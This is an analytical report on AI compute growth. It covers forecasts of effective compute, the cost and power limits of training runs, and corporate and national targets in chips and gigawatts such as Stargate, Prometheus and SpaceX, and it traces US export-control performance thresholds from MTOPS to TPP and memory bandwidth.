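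Capability is harder to grade because Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027 and "a jump as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4" has no agreed unit. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues allows a rough check. GPT-5 scores 1.05 higher than GPT-4 on it, a gain equivalent to about 2.7 orders of magnitude of extra compute. The models came out 29 months apart, so effective compute grew by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, though the estimate ranges from 0.95 to 1.6 depending on which family of Llama models sets the conversion rate. Aschenbrenner's sum gives 1.0 a year before unhobbling, but much of GPT-5's gain came from reasoning training, which he would have counted as unhobbling. His pace therefore looks about right or slightly too fast.

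Some of his specific predictions also held up. He wrote that models would gain a lot from thinking for longer, and OpenAI released o1 three months later. He expected models to solve GPQA, a science benchmark on which the best model of the time scored 60 per cent, within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports a score of 94.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The same review finds that his political predictions mostly failed, including a government takeover of the leading laboratories, though the deadline for that one hasn't passed.

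Exam scores are a weak guide to whether models could do an AI researcher's job, which was what he cared about most. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The forecasts that growth would soon be unaffordable

Other people extrapolated compute and drew the opposite conclusion. In 2018, Carey estimated that OpenAI's trend would outrun a company's $20 billion budget within four and a half years at most. The US government, spending $200 billion on one experiment, or about 1 per cent of GDP, could keep up for only five or six years. Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper to use would add only three or four years.

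Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated the extrapolation in 2022 and found that, if the trend continued, a single model would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. On the same trend, by the end of 2025 training one model would occupy every GPU in every data centre for three years. CSET expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, and advised governments to put more effort into training and attracting researchers who could make algorithms more efficient.

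Carey and CSET were right that the trend couldn't last. Had it continued until late 2026, the largest training run would have needed about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, a million times the estimate for Grok 4. Training compute instead grew 4× to 5× a year, which was affordable and still fast enough for compute to remain a main source of progress. CSET's own figures had suggested such growth was possible. It estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP) and cost about $200 million. That amount of compute is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training the same year CSET made its estimate.

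Company budgets also grew more than Carey assumed they could. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is close to $40 billion a year, twice Carey's ceiling for a single experiment, though it covers everything Anthropic runs.

His method still works with the slower trend. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days costs about $430 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, and perhaps $1 billion for newer chips. If compute grows 5× a year and a dollar buys 35 per cent more of it each year, the cost of a run grows 3.7-fold a year. It would reach $20 billion around 2029 and 1 per cent of US GDP, now about $300 billion, in 2031. Aschenbrenner would say this is too optimistic, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and what matters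 is the cost of building it. By his accounting, the leading developers have already passed $20 billion.

### Limits to 2030 and a national project

Money is only one constraint. An earlier Epoch AI study, which Berg and Ho use as their baseline, examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year to reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Starting from GPT-4's total, compute growing at that rate would reach this level in early 2030.

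Berg and Ho asked how much sooner a government could reach that scale if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share, 0.8 per cent, is now about $244 billion a year. They assumed that 80 per cent of the money would go to hardware for three years and that chip performance per dollar would improve by 30 per cent a year, starting from the H100. They also assumed a final training run of 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation in an 8-bit format. These assumptions give a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales instead gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a somewhat larger run. They settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and two years ahead of the ordinary trend.

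Their power estimate looks too low. They calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, which the gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. That figure makes sense only if they multiplied the chips' power by the 40 per cent utilisation listed in their notes, but low utilisation doesn't cut a chip's power draw in proportion. Without that factor, the requirement is about 18 GW. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, it would be 23 GW, though chips made in 2027 would need less.

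Electricity could therefore limit a national project much earlier than Berg and Ho thought. Aschenbrenner was also optimistic about supply. He estimated that 1,200 new gas wells and about $100 billion of power plants could run a 100 GW cluster, and that the most efficient plants take about two years to build. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027.

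### Whether orders of magnitude add up

The method assumes that each order of magnitude brings about the same improvement, which has held so far on the scale of Ho and colleagues. By their conversion to task length, each tenfold increase in compute makes the tasks a model can complete about four times as long. Five orders of magnitude would make them about 1,000 times as long, taking models from four-minute tasks to tasks of nearly 70 hours. The trend can show how fast models are improving, but not how long a task a model must handle before it can replace a researcher.

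Effective compute has a deeper problem, because researchers cannot count its algorithmic part and have to infer it. Most of their estimates run from about 3× to 6× a year. Over five years, 3× a year adds 2.4 orders of magnitude and 6× adds 3.9. The difference equals a year and a half of total growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. Cotra's lower rate would have added only 0.6 orders of magnitude over the same five years.

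Forecasters can also easily count the same gain twice. Ho and colleagues infer algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, so their rate covers anything that raises the scores, including reasoning training. A forecaster who adds unhobbling to that rate counts reasoning training twice. The calculation that put GPT-5 at 2.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 has a related weakness. Because it converts a gain in scores into effective compute, its result can be compared with the pace Aschenbrenner predicted, but it can't show that effective compute caused the gain.

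### What forecasters extrapolate now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, still uses effective compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much AGI will require. In its December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group argues that AI's performance on benchmarks now provides better evidence. It still defends the older method's record. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both used the brain's computing speed to predict AGI in the late 2020s, a prediction that looks far more reasonable now than it did then.

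The AI Futures Project relies on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. The project extends the trend in coding time horizons, then guesses what horizon would let AI replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for the help that AI gives its own developers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

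In the model, automated coding speeds up AI research, but the supply of chips still limits how many experiments researchers can run. This change in the modelling altered the forecast more than any new evidence did. With typical settings, the group's previous model predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted it in 2032.

The group also gives some weight to revenue. It estimated that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace they would earn $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group admits that the exercise is a bit silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI.

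Even the detailed model depends heavily on judgement. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, it puts the full automation of coding in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gives a 10 per cent chance that it happens by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it happens after 2085.

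## Setting company and national targets in chips and gigawatts

Companies and governments announce how much compute they intend to have, and between 2024 and 2025 the companies switched from counting chips to gigawatts. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents including its other chips. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still counting chips, and expected to have well over a million GPUs online by December. Two months later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he described his vision of "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", a rate he said would take years to reach. That would add 52 GW a year, compared with the roughly 30 GW that all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025.

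Some announcements from that period use both units. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that OpenAI and the software company Oracle planned 4.5 GW in addition to a 1.2 GW site at Abilene, Texas, and hoped to reach over two million AI chips. A gigawatt figure stays useful after the chips are replaced. OpenAI has since leased a campus in Ohio for 20 years, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to replace the chips there with each new generation. Planners have to arrange the campus's power supply now, without knowing how many chips it will hold in 2040.

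### Stargate's ten gigawatts

OpenAI first set the target for its largest building programme in dollars. Its *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on 21 January, describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, with the Japanese group SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The announcement contains no gigawatt figure. By 23 September, when the partners named five more sites, OpenAI (2025) was calling the January plan a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". That is $50 billion per gigawatt, the building cost given in *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*.

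In September 2025 OpenAI had nearly 7 GW planned and expected to secure all 10 GW by the end of the year. It seems to have missed that date. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, reports that the company had passed 10 GW and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, so unless the total was well above 10 GW, OpenAI was still short of its target at the end of January. The post compares the total with a 2029 deadline, which makes OpenAI look years early.

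OpenAI had secured contracts for computers that mostly did not exist yet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 GW as signed contracts and Stargate as a catch-all brand for OpenAI's data centre plans. Amazon accounted for 2 GW of the late additions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The best source on the sites is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which lists seven in the United States. The table gives each site's planned power for the whole facility, with later updates from Epoch AI's pages on individual sites.

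| Site | Planned power | Expected completion (April 2026) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2026 | Six of eight buildings delivered (September 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q4 2028 | Under construction (April 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2028 | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q4 2028 | Under construction, 0 MW running (July 2026) |
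| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q4 2028 | Foundations under way (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2028 | Foundations under way (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

The seven sites add up to more than 9 GW, enough to run about 20 million H100s, which is as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025.

Abilene has kept close to its schedule. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered 618 MW of IT power to OpenAI, three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 MW from 1 November, but its date for the last two buildings is a guess based on how long the earlier ones took. OpenAI has already used the site to train GPT-5.5.

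A data center's capacity is easy to overestimate, even with satellite images. On 17 April, Epoch AI estimated that the Abilene site was running at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked finished. Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, and the next day Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gave 0.3 GW for the whole facility.

Other parts of the programme have slipped or shrunk. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the Milam County and Lordstown sites could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that the Milam site will not be complete until the end of 2028. The Lordstown site is mainly a server factory, and the village has since banned new data centres. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900 MW site. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom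 because of energy costs and abandoned one in Norway.

### Meta's clusters and Musk's goal for 2027

Meta's targets also shifted from GPUs to gigawatts. At the end of 2023 it had two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, and it later emptied five working data centres to put 129,000 H100s into a single system, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Prometheus, a site in New Albany, Ohio, would reach 1 GW in 2026 and that Hyperion, in Louisiana, would grow to 5 GW over several years.

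Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, report in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase is complete and that Meta used it to train its Muse models. The site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and should eventually have about a million. *Inside Prometheus* doesn't say how much power the site uses today, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has reached its gigawatt target. The GPU count also overstates how many are in use. According to ServerNews' Russian report *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, which is based on Meta's own figures, only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each linked group work at one time, and the other eight are spares in case any fail. At that ratio, a million installed GPUs would mean about 890,000 working ones.

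*Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hyperion's cost has risen from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in under two years.

Musk has the most aggressive target. On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October 2026, he said he would be surprised if the company had less than 13 GW of compute running by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of 2026, so it would have to add about 10 GW in 2027. Tom's Hardware, in *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, cites analysts who compare that with everything Google has ever built.

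His chip figures are consistent with the near-term part. In September he listed 220,000 more GB300s for the first week of October and another 220,000 for November. At roughly 2.45 kW of IT power per GB300, each batch needs 0.54 GW. The first would bring SpaceX to about 2.2 GW, matching its finance chief's forecast for the end of October. The second would bring it to about 2.8 GW, within the range for the end of the year. As of 24 November, SpaceX had not confirmed the October figure.

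The 2027 part is harder to reach. According to the Russian report *По 200 000 ускорителей Nvidia GB300 каждый месяц* (2026), SpaceX plans to install 200,000 GB300s a month until the end of 2026 and to keep a similar pace in 2027, mostly with Nvidia's newer Rubin systems. That would be about 2.4 million chips in 2027, which would need only 5.9 GW if they were all GB300s. Rubin chips need more power, about 3.6 to 4.1 kW each by an estimate cited in Live Trading News, so that many would need between 8.6 and 9.9 GW. The plan would therefore reach Musk's 10 GW only if nearly every chip is a Rubin and none arrives late.

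Electricity is another obstacle. The SpaceX site in Memphis has 89 gas turbines that can produce about 2.5 GW, but Tom's Hardware reports that emissions rules will eventually limit the company to about 1.24 GW of its own turbines. It is allowed to run the rest only temporarily and has promised to phase them out by July 2027, midway through the year when it needs the most new power. The analysts still think 10 GW is possible if everything goes well, partly because Tesla, Musk's car company, can make much of the equipment.

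### What a gigawatt target does for the company that sets it

A company that wants a gigawatt in three years has to persuade other companies to start spending now, as OpenAI's Ohio lease shows. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the campus and build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for it. The first 800 MW should start running in 2028, with construction continuing until 2032. Because SB Energy is taking a large risk that OpenAI might leave, Nvidia has guaranteed the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss. Nvidia can justify the guarantee because the campus would hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

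Targets also help companies attract investors and recruits. When Zuckerberg announced Prometheus and Hyperion, he promised researchers at his new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Musk linked his 10 GW target to as much as $500 billion in revenue by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. SpaceX's AI business earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $30 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow about sixteenfold to reach $500 billion.

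Some targets bind the partners much more firmly than others. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for capacity into 2029, but IBTimes UK reports that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Musk also said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW, but Anthropic has not announced this and SpaceX has no contract for it. A smaller deal has already collapsed. In August 2026 the cloud company TensorWave provisionally agreed to rent up to 650 MW at a Texas campus from the developer Fermi, but the two missed the deadline for completing the agreement. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that TensorWave soon afterwards signed a contract to supply OpenAI with 457 MW at several other sites, and that Fermi announced a different customer for 600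 MW. Adding up the announcements could therefore count the same demand more than once.

### "Bragawatts"

Critics call gigawatts that exist only in press releases "bragawatts." The term started in the energy industry more than a decade ago, for solar and wind projects that had no chance of completion, according to *How do you measure AI firms’ gargantuan energy plans?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Waldemar Szlezak of the investment firm KKR applied it to AI in a Financial Times column, where he urged investors to look at how much power the grid could actually supply. AI executives now use it about their competitors. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology, a supply-chain company, is most suspicious of projects of a gigawatt or more and of companies that haven't secured any land.

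The biggest cut to a target so far was OpenAI's. It said it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and later lowered the figure to $600 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that is a drop from 28 GW to 12 GW, though OpenAI didn't announce it in gigawatts and has signed for much more capacity since April. In his latest claim, on 1 December 2026, Musk wrote that power generation for SpaceX's computing campus at Starbase, Texas, would probably reach 8 to 10 GW. IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'* points out that SpaceX's filing with the Texas regulator two weeks earlier proposed about 4.3 GW, and that Musk didn't explain where the rest would come from.

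I don't think the word fits the programmes as a whole. Abilene exists, Meta has trained models at Prometheus, and Musk's chip counts agree with his company's accounts. The dates and sizes given for future capacity are unreliable, and announcements rarely separate that capacity from what is already running. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has complained of having chips in inventory "that I can’t plug in", according to Tom's Hardware, so even chips that a company has bought may not be in use.

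### National plans

Governments were comparing countries by the speed of their computers long before AI companies set targets in gigawatts. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since June 1993. It uses a single test, Linpack, which measures how many FLOP/s a machine achieves while solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator took first place with about five times the speed of the best American machine, and Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, called it "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite. China held first place from 2013 until the United States regained it in 2018.

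The list also showed the problems with such rankings. Linpack overstates how fast the machines run many scientific programs. On HPCG, a newer test closer to those programs, they often reach only a few per cent of their Linpack speed. Entry is voluntary, and Chinese operators stopped submitting their fastest machines. Few AI companies submit their clusters either, so the list no longer shows which country has the most computing power.

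OpenAI has encouraged governments to think of AI in similar terms. In a September 2025 paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) listed chips, data, energy and skilled people as the resources a nation needs to generate compute, and pointed out that China was building 33 nuclear reactors while the United States was building none. Several governments had already set their own targets, mostly in chips.

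| Plan | Target | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Compute Roadmap (July 2025) | 420 "AI exaflops" of public computing by 2030 | About 21 |
| EU AI gigafactories (February 2025) | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each | 76 expressions of interest; formal call delayed to 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | At least 10,000 GPUs | About 38,000 |
| South Korea's GPU purchases (2025) | Over 50,000 GPUs for the government, in a national total of about 260,000 | About 13,000 bought |

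The British government put up to £2 billion behind its plan. Its target sounds enormous until someone converts the unit. An exaflop here is 10^18 FLOP/s, and the starting figure of 21 matches Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The numbers agree only if each chip counts at about 3.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Nvidia's 8-bit speed doubled for sparsity. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the machine's peak is about a quarter of that. At the same generous rating, 420 exaflops is equivalent to

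(420 × 10^18) ÷ (3.96 × 10^15) ≈ 106,000 H100s

or slightly more than xAI had at Colossus 1 in September 2024. The roadmap also forecasts that the country will need at least 6 GW of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, most of which private companies would have to build.

The European Commission wants a gigafactory to have about four times as many chips as the largest of the EU's existing "AI factories", public supercomputers open to companies and researchers. It set aside €20 billion to attract private investment. By June 2025 it had received proposals for 60 locations in 16 countries, but the formal competition, due at the end of that year, was delayed. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would have 500,000 in total, slightly fewer than the 550,000 that Musk reported at Colossus 2 in September 2026.

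India's cabinet approved about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the whole mission. The country reached more than three times its GPU target because the government used part of this money to subsidise the rental of GPUs that private cloud companies own, which was quicker than building a supercomputer first. The figure of 38,000 GPUs therefore counts chips of several types that suppliers have offered, and doesn't measure how many hours they have been used.

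In 2025 the South Korean government spent about 1.5 trillion won on roughly 13,000 GPUs, which it bought through domestic cloud companies. That October Nvidia announced that the country would get about 260,000 of its GPUs, but four-fifths of them were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, so the national total consists mostly of purchases by private companies.

### Whether such targets are worth setting

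One argument for hardware targets is that large sites take years to build. Epoch AI's page on the Milam site reports that earlier projects took a median of two to two and a half years to get from clearing land to one gigawatt, and OpenAI's Ohio campus will take until 2032. A government that waits until its researchers run out of compute will be years late. Outsiders can also check, at least roughly, whether a hardware target has been met, which they can't do with a promise to "lead in AI". For example, satellite pictures and a remark on Oracle's earnings call were enough to show how much of Abilene was running.

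However, a gigawatt is an input, and the amount of useful work it produces changes quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that its objective "is not to build the most infrastructure". She cites GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI improved how the surrounding software kept track of earlier reasoning. The model was unchanged and wrote a sixth as much text. Friar has reasons to play down size after OpenAI cut its spending plans, but her example is still valid. In *Abundant Intelligence*, by contrast, Altman suggested that 10 GW might let AI work out how to cure cancer, but he gave no calculation to support this.

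According to Exame, Meta's Prometheus cluster was already partly running in July 2026, when model quality was still the weak point of the company's strategy. Meta needed that hardware for the better models that came in October, but for several months the cluster would have been a poor guide to the company's position.

The objection is more serious for governments, because a company with idle chips loses money and soon notices. A ministry can meet a target for installed GPUs even if few people use them, or if many people want to but can't without help. Friar asks how quickly new capacity becomes productive, how efficiently it is used and what demand it serves. A ministry could answer the same questions by publishing how many hours its GPUs ran and how many projects they served. This should be easy in India, where the government pays part of the cost of each GPU hour people use.

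## Drawing export limits by chip performance

Since the Cold War, the United States has limited the computing power that other countries may buy from it. An official formula turns the specifications of a computer or chip into a score, and exporters need a licence to sell anything above a certain score to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS has repeatedly changed the formula as engineers have found ways to deliver more useful computing without raising the score.

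### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s, export limits used a performance score measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score added up the operations a computer's processors could do each second, giving less weight to those on shorter numbers. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

Several MTOPS limits applied at once, for different legal purposes. In January 1996 the Clinton administration also sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence to ship to tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

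| Period | MTOPS | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, which needed special safeguards |
| Until 1998 | 260 | General national-security control on computers (2,000 afterwards) |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | Licence for high performance computers |
| From January 1996 | 2,000 | Licence for military or weapons-related buyers in tier 3 |
| From January 1996 | 7,000 | Licence for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
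| From January 1996 | 10,000 | Licence for tier 2 |
| From August 2000 | 28,000 | Licence for any buyer in tier 3 (45,000 for tier 2) |
| By 2003 | 190,000 | Licence for any buyer in tier 3 |

The limits of 195 and 190,000 MTOPS belong to different tests, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't show how much the controls loosened. For a civilian buyer in China, the limit rose 27-fold in about seven years, from 7,000 to 190,000. It doubled every 18 months, roughly the pace at which processors were improving. Officials were setting the limit just above the performance of computers that ordinary shops would soon sell. In August 2000 they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they chose 28,000.

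The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought the evidence for such changes was thin. Its report *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled by 1997, but it gave no data to support this. It was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but it covered only American military uses because the government had too little information about other countries' uses. GAO's own check suggested that tier 3 countries could not easily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers. Yet the Commerce Department approved 42 licences in 1997, down from 395 in 1995, and exporters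 shipped 77 of the computers to China without individual licences.

GAO also warned that buyers could add processors to a machine after export, or link many small machines into a cluster. Officials who visited a buyer could confirm that a computer was still there, but not what it was doing.

### Why clusters defeated the measure

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3 countries. One such cluster, though not necessarily as fast, was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

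The limit applied to individual machines, and clusters could be built from parts too common to control. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100-MTOPS model was due that autumn. A computer with four of the new processors would score about 24,000, below the limit, so anyone could buy it without a licence. Two of these computers linked together would nominally exceed the limit. But officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because users had to schedule jobs and move data between machines by hand.

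MTOPS also measured the performance of a single machine poorly. GAO reported that the score depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data arrived from memory or other processors. A group of government and industry experts had found that real performance differed from the score by as much as a factor of two.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure in weighted teraflops (WT), following an agreement among the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology. The new formula counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, or by 0.3 for other processors. With the limit at 0.75 WT, a cluster of ordinary processors needed a licence at

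0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion FLOP/s

while a vector supercomputer needed one at about 0.83 trillion. BIS had concluded that MTOPS wrongly equated clusters of cheap processors with specially built vector machines, which mattered more for weapons work. It chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already appeared on the TOP500 list. The change made the score more accurate, but BIS had largely given up trying to control clusters.

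BIS also dropped operations on short numbers from the formula because cheap processors did them so easily that these operations could double a machine's score without making it much better at scientific calculations. Neural networks later turned out to train well on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a formula for AI chips had to count operations on short numbers again.

### Scoring AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current rules, which controlled exports of advanced computing chips and computers containing them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Exporting a chip to China required a licence if its speed in trillions of FLOP/s, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, came to 4,800 or more and it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 only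 just met both conditions. Its speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit gives 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links of its H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, at more than three times the rule's limit for arithmetic speed. Slower links make it harder to divide a model among many chips, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s.

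In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and made total processing performance (TPP) the main test. The definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step is two operations, so the first two terms together are the chip's ordinary speed in trillions of FLOP/s. For an H100,

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives the same score, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The score uses the peak speed without the factor of two that Nvidia adds for sparsity.

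Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main limits as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 combined with a performance density of 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a company could get round the rule the way cluster builders had got round MTOPS. A chip with a quarter of an H100's silicon would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four. The density limit covers the smaller chip because its density is still about 19.

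BIS also created a lower band of chips that exporters could sell only with a licence or after advance notice. The band starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside it. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so its TPP is 2,368. It has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 2.9.

### Why memory bandwidth became a second limit

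The H20 was much better at some work than its TPP suggested. To write each token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. If it serves one user at a time, the speed of the answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and an H20 reads 4,000, so the upper limits are

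3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second (H100)

4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second (H20)

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but can generate text almost a fifth faster. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then reads the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Even so, inference is a growing share of AI work, because reasoning models need a lot of it in training and in use.

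| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Over the October 2022 limit |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Over the October 2022 limit |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Under the 2022 limit, over the 2023 one |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 limits, but needed a licence from April 2025 |
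| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| GB200 (each GPU) | about 40,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Over every limit |

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change as closing potential loopholes. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth. It allowed H20 sales again that summer.

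### Caps on whole countries

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework took effect on 13 January, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, and most companies had until 15 May to comply. Companies in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without a licence if they met certain requirements. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained almost completely barred from buying them.

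Every other country got an allocation for 2025 to 2027, which PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* mentions without giving its size. The basic amount was 790 million TPP, or

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

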